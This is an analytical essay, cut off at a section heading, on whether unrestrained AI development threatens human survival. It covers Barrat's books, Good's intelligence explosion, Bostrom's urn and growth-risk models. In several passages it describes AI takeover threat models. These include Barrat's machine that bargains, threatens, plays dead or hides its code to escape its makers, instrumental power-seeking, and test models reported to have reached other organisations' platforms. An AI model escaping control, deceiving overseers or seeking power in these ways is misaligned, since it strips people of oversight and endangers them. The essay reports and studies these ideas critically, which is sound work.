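# Can Humanity Survive the Unrestrained Pursuit of Advanced AI?

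## What does the argument say, and what would count as not surviving?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build computer systems that can do what normally takes human intelligence. Some people who study it think that making these systems ever more capable without adequate caution could end the human species or its control over its own future. The American documentary filmmaker James Barrat popularized this argument in *Our Final Invention* (2013). Barrat wrote that AI could drive mankind to extinction, and that this outcome is "not just possible, but likely" unless people begin preparing for it very carefully. His publisher, Macmillan, described the book's subject as "the perils of the heedless pursuit of advanced AI". Barrat compares AI with nuclear fission, which can light cities or burn them down, and his complaint is about people who build AI before they know how to control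 it.

Without its scenarios, the argument comes to four premises and a conclusion. After each stands the later question that tests it.

1. AI will come to exceed human ability. (*Why might superhuman AI be the last invention?*)
2. Such systems may have goals that conflict with ours. (*Why would a more capable machine act against people?*)
3. If they do, they could prevail. (*Could AI kill every human being, or end human control without doing so?*)
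4. Competition will bring these systems about before anyone can control them. (*Why would developers press on, and what restrains them?*)
5. So human survival is at stake. (*How probable is the catastrophe, and what are the estimates worth?*)

Because the second premise is only that AI systems may have conflicting goals, the conclusion is only that survival may be in danger, which is all "at stake" means here. Barrat's "likely" is a stronger claim and needs stronger premises. If each of the four premises is 80 percent probable given the ones before it, the probability that all four are true is about 41 percent, which falls short of likely. Each would have to be about 84 percent probable to bring the total past one half. A 41 percent chance of losing everything would still be worrying. Barrat's "likely" also applies only if nobody prepares, so the fourth premise is the one people could most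 directly make false.

### What each premise claims

Four terms help explain the first premise. Narrow AI does one thing, such as playing chess or searching the web. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good called this an "ultraintelligent machine" and described it as "the last invention that man need ever make". An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-sustaining growth in AI capability caused by AI improving AI.

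Barrat opens his book with an explosion of this kind. Scientists have built a system, the Busy Child, that rewrites its own program every few minutes and becomes 3 percent more intelligent each time. Within two days it is a thousand times more intelligent than any human. The arithmetic is right. Starting from human level, a thousandfold increase at 3 percent compound growth takes about 234 rewrites, or one about every 12 minutes for 48 hours. But the 3 percent is an assumption. Nothing in the scenario rules out each improvement making the next one harder to find, which would slow the growth. The premise would still hold if AI took thirty years to pass human ability, though people would have longer to notice and respond.

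The second premise is about alignment, which means that an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. A system is misaligned when they don't. A system can be said to have a goal if it reliably acts to bring about some result, whatever goes on inside it. Barrat does not think a misaligned machine would hate people, but it could still harm them, just as farmers plough up the nests of field mice without hating the mice. A badly worded instruction could be enough to cause such harm. In *How To Maintain Dominance Over Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of his 2025 book, Barrat gives the example of a system that is told to eliminate cancer and does so by eliminating people.

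His more general point is that a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it is still running and has plenty of energy and money. Very different goals would therefore give an agent the same reasons to preserve itself and gain resources, a claim called instrumental convergence. If the claim is right, we should expect power-seeking, in which an AI system acts to gain or keep control over resources or decisions that people did not grant it. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected in 2013 that the AI of the day had no such drives. Barrat's argument is weaker when he asks readers to imagine waking up in a prison guarded by mice. A reader's wish to escape is mostly evidence about human motives, and the same chapter warns at length against reading those into machines.

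Barrat supports the third premise with the gap in ability between the machine and its makers. His trapped machine can bargain with its makers, threaten them, play dead, or hide its own code in a gift of software, and they have to make only one mistake for it to escape. This is plausible, but it depends heavily on the phrase "a thousand times more intelligent", which isn't based on any measurement. An IQ score ranks people against one another and has no true zero, so nobody knows what a thousand times a person's intelligence would be. The premise needs evidence about particular abilities, such as breaking into computers or persuading people, and about how well people can defend themselves.

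The fourth premise is about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Unrestrained pursuit is development in which competition sets the pace, whether or not there is evidence that people can control the systems. Without this premise, the other three would be a good reason to wait. Barrat thinks hardly anyone will wait, because a virtual human brain at the price of a computer would be the most lucrative commodity in history, as he told Smithsonian magazine in *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*.

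### Three ways of not surviving

"Survival" is the least precise word in the argument. The broader term "existential catastrophe" covers extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Three endpoints count as existential catastrophes here.

Human extinction means that no living human remains. Barrat's example is a swarm of microscopic machines that copy themselves out of whatever matter is available, until their waste heat burns up the biosphere and kills everyone they have not already taken apart. He says each machine takes a minute and a half to copy itself, and that there would be more than 68 billion after ten hours. These figures are inconsistent, because reaching 68 billion takes 36 doublings, or 54 minutes at that speed. Taking ten hours to reach that number would mean a copying time of nearly 17 minutes. The error doesn't undermine the argument, which needs only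 some way of killing everyone, but it is a reason not to rely on the scenario's numbers.

Irreversible collapse means that people survive but civilisation breaks down and never recovers. In Barrat's scenario, an escaped machine seizes electricity, communications, fuel and water through the internet and uses them to blackmail people. It would be irreversible collapse if the attack wrecked these systems instead and the survivors never managed to rebuild.

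Permanent disempowerment means that people survive but lose, for good, any real influence over the course of civilisation. Barrat told Smithsonian magazine that humans steer the future because they are the smartest creatures on the planet, and that once smarter creatures share it, "they'll steer the future". In his 2025 summary he credits the idea to the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. Disempowered people might even live comfortably, much as pets do.

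Evidence for one of these outcomes isn't necessarily evidence for the others, though it is easy to treat it that way. Suppose a test shows that an AI system can shut down a regional power grid. This is weak evidence for collapse, since engineers repair grids, and very little evidence for extinction, because people lived without electricity for nearly all of their history. A collapse might even prevent disempowerment, because a civilisation under machine control would need working power stations. Or suppose companies and ministries hand most of their decisions to AI and then find that they cannot take them back. That would be serious evidence of disempowerment, but no evidence that the systems were about to kill anyone. An AI system that designed a pathogen able to kill every human being would be evidence for extinction even if it had obeyed a human murderer at every step, with no loss of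 control.

Barrat moves between the endpoints. His first chapter is about extinction, while much of what he told Smithsonian magazine is about machines taking control. A reader convinced that machines will take control does not yet have a reason to believe that humans will go extinct.

### Barrat's books and their critics

Barrat came to the subject in 2000, when he interviewed the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Clarke for a television documentary about *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Kurzweil expected only good things from machines that surpass people, and Brooks expected them to be allies. Clarke expected a struggle for survival that humans would probably lose, which so upset Barrat's assumptions that he began interviewing AI researchers. They included Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation that works on making advanced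 AI safe. Good had died by then, but Barrat went to Virginia to meet Good's friends. He recounts the trip in a chapter that appeared online as *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*.

He credited the foundations of the argument to Good, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the AI developer Steve Omohundro. He described his own addition as the point that people would misuse AI on the way to human-level systems, well before any superintelligence. The book mainly explained the argument in plain language to people who had never heard it.

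Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, reviewed Barrat's book in October 2013 for Scientific American's blog network, in a piece also titled *Our Final Invention*. He disclosed that he knew Barrat, that the book cited his research, and that he was an unpaid adviser to MIRI. He agreed with Barrat that the subject is important, writing that even an outside chance of a major AI event deserves serious attention. He judged that chance to be much higher than that of a major asteroid impact, but gave no calculation. He called the book "quite weak" on solutions and counted only about half a chapter on what anyone could do. Barrat more or less conceded this when Smithsonian magazine asked him which questions he had left unanswered. His reply began with "Solutions", though he did suggest a conference of AI developers to agree on safety rules, like the one that genetic engineers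 held at Asilomar, California, in the 1970s.

Baum also pointed out that the argument had no scientific consensus behind it. Most AI researchers dismissed the idea of an AI takeover, and in a study he had conducted in 2009, even researchers who worked on AGI disagreed about what would happen and when. Baum wasn't sure either. Peter (2014), an investor who reviewed *Our Final Invention* on his blog, thought Barrat "insufficiently curious" about why so many experts disagreed. This seems fair. Barrat gave Smithsonian magazine several explanations for how little AI researchers were doing about the danger: some thought human-level AI was too far off to worry about, many had contracts with the American military's research agency and avoided issues they considered political, and people in general are slow to react to disasters. Only the first explanation can be checked against facts about AI. The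 others assume the danger is real and explain why someone might ignore it.

Expert opinion has changed since then, but experts still disagree. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, includes a chapter on loss of control as one of the risks of AI. It leaves open whether progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.

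Barrat returned to the subject twice. The Bookseller (2023) reported that Quercus would publish the book in Britain for the first time that July, with a new preface. The preface opens with the resignation from Google of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. It offers new supporters more than new premises. By then, many researchers had come to agree with warnings like Barrat's, and companies were releasing powerful AI to the public. He ends the preface by saying that he is frightened.

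Barrat's second book on the subject, *The Intelligence Explosion* (2025), applies the argument to generative AI, which produces text and images on request. His main charge is that such systems are black boxes, meaning that their designers can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot explain what happens in between. He said much the same about neural networks in 2013, when they were one technique among several. By 2025 the whole AI race depended on them, so the point matters much more. He also dwells on abilities that appear in larger models without anyone having programmed them and, according to Kirkus Reviews, on the competition between OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. He is more pessimistic than in 2013, and now says that he doesn't "think we're going to make it". Publishers Weekly's review quotes that line and complains that he gives little room to other perspectives and that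 the book "frightens more than it convinces".

### From 2013 to the end of 2026

In 2013, when Baum wrote that no human-level AGI existed, the machines that beat people did so at one task each: Deep Blue at chess and Watson at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* At the end of 2026, a single model writes software, builds financial models and works on scientific problems. Three American companies released new flagship models within nine days of each other that November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026): Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, Gemini 4 Carbon from Google and GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI. OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level on its own scale of dangerous capabilities, according to passages that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*. The same passages say that Astra is the first model OpenAI has released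 to be rated "High" for the ability to improve AI. An OpenAI researcher says that the model surpasses top human intelligence in some domains. However, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored 12 percent on a test of hard professional tasks in fields from chip design to law. The test was built to be difficult for frontier models, so the score mostly shows how much they could still improve. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, also by Mowshowitz, finds that Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. A model like this is not superintelligence, and whether it counts as AGI depends on how strictly one reads "most intellectual tasks".

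In Barrat's opening scenario, fictional scientists disconnect the Busy Child from the internet once they see what is coming. A developer has now taken the same precaution with a real system. *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI paused the training of its most capable systems and resumed it only after cutting off the models' internet access. Test versions of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had earlier got into other organisations' online platforms. These incidents fall far short of Barrat's scenario, in which a machine becomes a thousand times smarter than its makers over a weekend.

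In 2013, Barrat wrote that readers may have heard the same doomsday warning about nanotechnology and genetic engineering, and he wondered why AI was missing from the list. Such a list reflects a wider claim that continued invention will, without new safeguards, produce something civilisation cannot survive. "Perils-of-progress argument" is a description of this wider claim, not an established name for it. AI might be dangerous even if invention in general is not. But if the wider claim is true, a civilisation that solved the problem of AI would still be in danger from later inventions.

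## Does technological progress as such endanger survival?

The argument that technological progress endangers human survival is older than the current alarm about AI. In a well-known essay, *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) could make humans extinct.

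Joy saw two differences between the new technologies and the weapons of the twentieth century. Building an atomic bomb takes rare materials and secret information, but he thought a small group or even one person could misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone. Engineered germs and self-copying machines also multiply, while a bomb explodes only once. The claim about knowledge has held up unevenly, since training the most capable AI models still takes data centres that few companies can afford.

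Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, took up the point about individuals in *Our Final Century* (2003). In an article on the book's argument, he imagined millions of people who could each set off a doomsday machine, so that one person's mistake could kill everyone. He doubted that things would get that far. Long before then, millions of people would be able to cause harm on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks, and a society that knew it couldn't prevent the next one might break down. *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, Tickell's review of the book, quotes Rees's odds of "no better than 50-50" that our present civilisation will last out the century, though Tickell had more faith in human ingenuity. The odds are for the survival of civilisation, not the species, although the book's subtitle refers to a threat to "Humanity's Survival".

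### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument more exact in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. People have drawn many balls so far, none of them black. But they can't put a ball back, and if the urn contains a black one, they will eventually draw it unless they stop drawing.

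Bostrom's example of a black ball is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough, Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would have had the same idea. Governments could have closed the physics departments, but the reason would have leaked, and nobody could have rid the world of glass. Even in the version Bostrom calls optimistic, attackers destroy many cities and the police may execute people on the spot for owning the wrong materials. Szilard could not have known in 1933 which of these worlds he lived in, and bombs turned out to be hard to build because of physics rather than anyone's caution.

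Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
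- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of human motives. Many act from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this residual. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people, enough to attack every big city several times over. He estimates that changing the minds of half of them would cut the risk from technologies like easy nukes by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows whether a given black ball would take one attacker or a hundred thousand to cause a disaster, and halving the residual prevents the disaster only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one.

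Easy nukes are one of four types of vulnerability in his paper:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that someone in the apocalyptic residual is almost sure to cause it | Easy nukes |
| Type-2a | A few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so | A nuclear first strike that the victim could not answer |
| Type-2b | A great many people each gain by doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | Global warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C |
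| Type-0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people go ahead in good faith | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into "strange matter" |

Physicists have had to take one possible hidden danger of new technology seriously. Before the first atomic test in 1945, they worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, but calculated that it wouldn't. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a new bomb, Castle Bravo, would yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in it would contribute nothing. If the atmosphere had been flammable and the physicists of 1945 had made a similar mistake, their test would have ended human history.

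Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. That could mean 1.2 billion deaths, but it is far short of extinction, and civilisation might well recover. He mentions a version of the hypothesis that concerns existential catastrophe, but sets it aside. So the hypothesis doesn't by itself support Joy's warning about extinction. Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

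His general remedy is to leave the default condition through policing that can stop almost any forbidden act before it happens and global governance strong enough to bind states. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a necklace of cameras and microphones, and AI checks the recordings for suspicious activity. He calculates that it would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. He admits that such a system could also help a despotic regime suppress rebellion, and that a world government with a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. Such an outcome, if permanent, could also count as an existential catastrophe. The remedy is therefore attractive only to someone already fairly sure that the urn contains a black ball.

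### How fast would risk have to fall?

Whether disaster is only a matter of time, as the urn suggests, depends on how the yearly risk changes. If civilisation has a 1 percent chance of destroying itself every year, its chance of surviving a century is about 37 percent (0.99^100), and its chance of surviving for ever is zero. But if the risk starts at 1 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the yearly risks add up to only about 10 percent over all time, and civilisation has about a 90 percent chance of never destroying itself.

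A falling risk isn't always enough to ensure survival. Suppose the risk is 1 in 100 in the first year, 1 in 101 in the second, 1 in 102 in the third, and so on. The annual risk approaches zero, but the chance of surviving *n* years is 99/(99 + *n*), which also approaches zero as *n* grows.

| Yearly risk | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
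| 1 in 100, then 1 in 101, then 1 in 102 ... | 50% | 9% | 0% |
| 1%, falling by a hundredth each year | 53% | 37% | 37% |
| 1%, falling by a tenth each year | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if the yearly risks of extinction add up to a finite total. This leaves out natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, but they matter little over centuries. One estimate puts the natural risk of extinction below 1 in 870,000 per year, or about 0.01 percent per century.

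By the same arithmetic, Rees's even odds for the century correspond to a constant risk of about 0.7 percent a year. Joy cites the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction is at least 30 percent, but gives no period for it. A 30 percent risk would be 0.36 percent a year over one century, or 0.07 percent a year over five.

The perils-of-progress argument therefore requires both that technology is dangerous and that the risk doesn't fall fast enough. Bostrom gives two reasons to expect the latter: people can't un-invent a dangerous technology, and international agreements can take decades to negotiate even when the danger is obvious. Both superpowers feared nuclear war throughout the Cold War, when their combined arsenals peaked at some 70,000 warheads, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament.

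This is good evidence that a known danger can last a long time and that the risk won't vanish by itself. It is much weaker evidence about how large the danger is or whether it is shrinking by 0.1% or 10% a year, and the arithmetic depends on that rate. Nobody has measured the yearly risk that technology will end civilisation, and it's hard to see how anyone could measure it directly, since the event has never happened.

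### Progress also produces protection

Technological progress also produces defences, such as vaccines, smoke alarms and early-warning systems. Joy considered this, but thought that defences against the new technologies would be unachievable, or at least as dangerous as what they were meant to stop. His example was nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler's proposal for a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would hunt down runaway replicators. Joy objected that it might malfunction and attack the biosphere itself.

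That may be right about Drexler's machines, but it doesn't generalise well. A vaccine is less dangerous than a plague. A technology can also protect people without blocking an attack. Submarines carrying ballistic missiles couldn't stop a warhead, but nuclear strategists widely believe they made the Cold War safer, because neither side could hope to destroy the other's submarines in a surprise attack and so neither gained much by striking first.

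Bostrom answers that the order of inventions matters. For example, a vaccine should exist before anyone can build the germ. He therefore recommends "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This can help even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, but not if attack has a permanent advantage over defence. Bostrom thinks nuclear weapons may be a case in which no protective technology is possible. The objection shows that some dangers will pass, but anyone who uses it against the whole argument has to show that protection will arrive in time for the worst dangers.

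### Could faster growth be safer?

Some economists go further and argue that faster progress can reduce the total danger. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a simple model in which the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. Total risk is then the risk at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels. Faster growth shortens the time spent at each level without changing the yearly risk there. If humanity takes a century to pass through a stretch of technology that carries a 1 percent yearly risk, it has a 37 percent chance of surviving. If it takes fifty years, the chance is about 60 percent. Stopping partway would be the worst choice, because humanity would then face the 1 percent risk every year until a catastrophe occurred.

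In this model, speeding up technological progress never increases total risk. If the dangerous period eventually ends, it's better to reach the end sooner, and if it never ends, catastrophe is certain at any speed. But the model gives no reason to think that the period ends. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede this, and say that someone who relied on the model alone would be accelerating on a "blind hope".

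Their second model is meant to explain this. Better technology always raises the risk directly, but society can lower it by consuming less than it could. Let *A* be the level of technology, which is also the most that society could consume, and let *x* be the fraction of *A* that it does consume. The yearly risk is proportional to *A*^α × *x*^β, where β is greater than α, so the risk is more sensitive to the fraction consumed than to the level of technology.

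Suppose α = 1, β = 2 and technology has grown sixteenfold. If society consumes only an eighth of what it could, it still consumes twice as much as before (16 ÷ 8), and its yearly risk is a quarter of what it was (16 ÷ 8²). So people can grow richer and safer at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that a well-run society would choose something like this as it got rich, because an extra car or holiday is worth less to people who have plenty, and they have more to lose if everyone dies. Risk rises while people are poor, then falls once they are rich enough to give up some consumption for safety. Economists call this path a Kuznets curve and have described pollution the same way. Faster growth makes risk start falling sooner.

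The conclusion depends on assumptions, several of which are doubtful. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of an earlier version of the model, points out that the model's equation for risk has little empirical support, and that whether humanity survives in the long run depends on the values chosen for the constants. In that earlier version, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner conceded that catastrophe might be unavoidable if a bigger economy raises risk steeply and the returns to research diminish quickly.

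A more practical difficulty is that the careful society in the model has a single planner. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the model, a commenter objects that countries may spend on dangerous technology for fear of being conquered, however rich they become. Bostrom's semi-anarchic default condition describes a world without a planner, so anyone who accepts his account should expect the Kuznets curve to arrive late or not at all.

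Trammell and Aschenbrenner also show how acceleration can be fatal. Their results assume that everything affecting risk speeds up together, but safety might instead improve at a pace that acceleration doesn't change, while dangerous technology advances faster. They give a case of this kind in which the total risk is finite on the slow path and infinite on the fast one, so acceleration alone reduces the chance of long-run survival to zero.

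Finally, some danger comes from developing a technology rather than living with it, as in the atomic test of 1945. If each experiment has a fixed chance of disaster, doing it sooner does not change the risk, and never doing it would be safest. The revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) reaches a more qualified conclusion than the 2024 paper. The growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high, but growth beyond that rate does trade safety for consumption. This happens if risk rises more than proportionally with the number of experiments under way at once, because faster growth then makes the experiments more dangerous in total (revised version, reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026).

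*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk (2023)* draws a more modest lesson from such models. As societies grow richer, they tend to put safety ahead of growth, so other things being equal, safety deserves more weight than acceleration. This seems a better reading than "faster is safer". The models refute the idea that standing still is safe in a world that already has nuclear weapons. But they don't show whether to speed up one particular technology, because that would not be a balanced acceleration.

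### Haven't people always said this?

Brown and Duguid, in a reply to Joy, recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts predicted a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists predicted nuclear apocalypse. Neither has happened. In his own essay, Joy thought the breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that could build almost anything from atoms, was quite likely within 20 years, but it had not come by 2020. He also thought intelligent robots might be possible by 2030. That forecast is still open, and it looks considerably better now than when Barrat wrote his first book.

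A run of failed alarms is a reason to distrust the next one, especially if it comes with a date, but the list is less informative than it looks. It leaves out failed reassurances, such as the calculation for Castle Bravo, and some alarms may have failed because people acted on them. It can also be hard to tell whether an alarm failed. Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that bioterror or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. The bet was still unsettled when UnHerd wrote about it after that date, because the result depended on whether Covid-19 had escaped from a laboratory.

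Even a perfect record would offer limited reassurance. Suppose people have drawn a large number of balls from the urn, none of them black, and that they began by treating every possible fraction of black balls as equally likely. Their chance of drawing the same number again without a black one is then only about one in two. Someone who began by thinking there might well be no black balls would calculate a higher chance, but the record alone can't show which starting assumption is right.

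Survivorship is a deeper problem, because nobody could look back on a history in which humanity had died out. Imagine 1,000 civilisations that each faced a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction from 1945 to 2026. About 443 would survive, and their historians would all record 81 years without extinction. With a yearly risk of 0.01 percent, about 992 would survive, and their historians would record the same. Philosophers disagree about how much the historians can infer. If they may treat their own survival as evidence, 81 years of it favours the lower risk by only a little over two to one.

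This worry applies to extinction much more than to smaller disasters. An event that killed 15 percent of humanity would leave billions of people to record it, and no invention has killed that large a share since 1945. So history is evidence against the view that devastation in Bostrom's sense has been very likely in any given year. It is weaker evidence against the risk of extinction, unless extinction would usually follow a series of smaller disasters that people would have noticed.

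### Are we in a time of perils?

Many people who worry about these risks hope that the danger is temporary. Joy quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that some planetary civilisations survive a "time of perils" while others perish. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that supporters of the "time of perils" view have given little argument for it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner repeat this criticism and try to answer it with their second model. Thorstad criticised an earlier draft of that model, but they believe his criticism does not apply to the current version.

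The view matters because much of the case for reducing these risks depends on it. *Summary* (Harris, 2023) outlines a paper in which Thorstad challenges the claim that such work has astronomical value. Simple arithmetic supports the challenge. If civilisation faces a 1 percent risk every year for ever, it can expect about 99 more years, and making the coming year safe adds only one. But if the risk falls by a tenth each year, making the first year safe raises the chance of surviving for ever by almost one percentage point. So even when risk is high, today's precautions are enormously valuable only if the risk is going to fall.

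Thorstad's criticism weakens the hope of a safe period later more than it weakens the fear that technological progress endangers survival. If he is right that there is little reason to expect such a period, then either the risk isn't very high now, or it is high and humanity will probably not last long. The second possibility is consistent with the perils-of-progress argument.

### Why AI is a special case

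Joy listed robots as one of three dangers, and Bostrom's paper treats AI mainly as a surveillance tool and a possible source of new weapons. But AI differs from the other technologies in Bostrom's urn, such as bombs, because a capable enough AI system could invent new technologies itself. An AI system that can do research could produce new pathogens, and also new vaccines against them, faster than human scientists could.

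If AI speeds up danger and protection equally, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model suggests that humanity would get through the dangerous period sooner and more safely. But AI could speed up danger more than protection. A system might design a pathogen in an afternoon, while a vaccine would still need human trials and a treaty would still need governments to agree. That would be close to their fatal case, in which technology advances faster than a kind of safety that improves only with time. The even odds of another run of draws as long as the last would also look worse if the next run took decades rather than thousands of years.

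AI also fits badly into Bostrom's list of motives, which covers only human ones. Unlike a glass-and-battery bomb, an AI system with its own goals might cause a catastrophe without a person choosing to set it off. The number of people in the apocalyptic residual would then no longer measure the danger. Such a system could also invent a better AI system, after which people might no longer set the pace of invention.

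## Why might superhuman AI be the last invention?

I. J. Good, a codebreaker with Alan Turing in the Second World War, made his remark about the last invention in his 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. According to Barrat, Good later said that learning about artificial neural networks, which loosely imitate brain cells, had moved him to write the paper. The argument is only a few sentences long, and some of its steps are much stronger than others.

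### Good's argument step by step

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would be better at it than the best human designer. Since people designed this machine, it ought to be able to design a better one.

The argument has a small gap, because the definition compares the machine with individual people, but teams build such machines. The machine could be a better engineer than anyone at OpenAI and still achieve less in a year than the whole company does.

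Copying AI systems would probably close the gap. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many automated researchers one company could run. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. OpenAI's computers can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, each day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person one working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's.

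Good's next step is much weaker. He says that since the machine could design even better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. But being able to design one better machine doesn't guarantee a long series of them. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote Good's sentence and reply that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or another input runs short. "Recursive self-improvement" is the current name for the process Good had in mind.

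Good's line about the last invention comes with a condition, that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out that people who quote the passage almost always leave this condition out. Good expected the machine, rather than people, to work out how to control it, so it would have to be obedient before anyone knew how to keep it obedient. That is possible, because a machine might start out obedient and give advice that keeps its successors obedient too. But people would have trouble checking the advice, and Good doesn't show in the passage that the machine would start out docile.

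### The last we need to make, or the last we get to make

The meaning of "last invention" depends on Good's condition that the machine be docile. If it is, people will not need to invent anything else. They could still invent for pleasure, as they still play chess, but the machine would do it better. If the machine isn't docile, it may be the last thing people are able to invent, either because they are dead or because nothing they invent can change what happens to them. The title of Barrat's first book relies on this second meaning. Both outcomes require an intelligence explosion, so evidence that an explosion is coming is not enough to show that people would be worse off.

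Good had the happy outcome in mind in 1965, when he opened his paper with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Barrat thinks he meant that people faced so many problems, such as the arms race and pollution, that only better thinking could save them. The word "early" makes this a version of the argument for hurrying through a dangerous period. But Good also saw that the machine would create problems. In a 1962 chapter, he expected it to cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and to cause unemployment by designing cheap robots. He thought it would have to give good political advice to make up for this.

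Good later changed his mind. Barrat found this in a short biography that Good wrote of himself, in the third person, when a computing society gave him an award in 1998. Good wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat suspects only Good's assistant knew it existed.

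Good had become more pessimistic about people, and his reason belongs with the premise about competition. He gave no new argument about intelligence or the explosion, so the change isn't much evidence about machines.

### Forerunners, and how the dates turned out

Others expected machines to take over before Good did. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a New Zealand newspaper. He argued that machines were evolving much faster than living things, and that people would end up serving them as horses and dogs serve people. Turing cited Butler in a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*, where he said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Good added a clear explanation of how machines could get so far ahead, which was by designing their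 own successors rather than being bred by people, as Butler had imagined.

In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) gave the event its popular name. He borrowed "singularity" from a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann and used it for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and old ways of predicting the future stop working. He thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but ignored its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

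Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. Vinge believed that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, by 2023, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The 2023 forecast failed, unless one counts superhuman ability in particular fields. At the end of 2026, the 2005–2030 forecast still has four years left.

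Vinge's window looks more plausible now than it did for most of the time since 1993, and some people think the event has begun. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that leading AI developers believed they had reached the singularity. But Axios defined this as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution. This is a much weaker condition than Vinge's, since an AI system can speed up AI research without being more intelligent than the people it helps. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

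### How strong does the feedback have to be?

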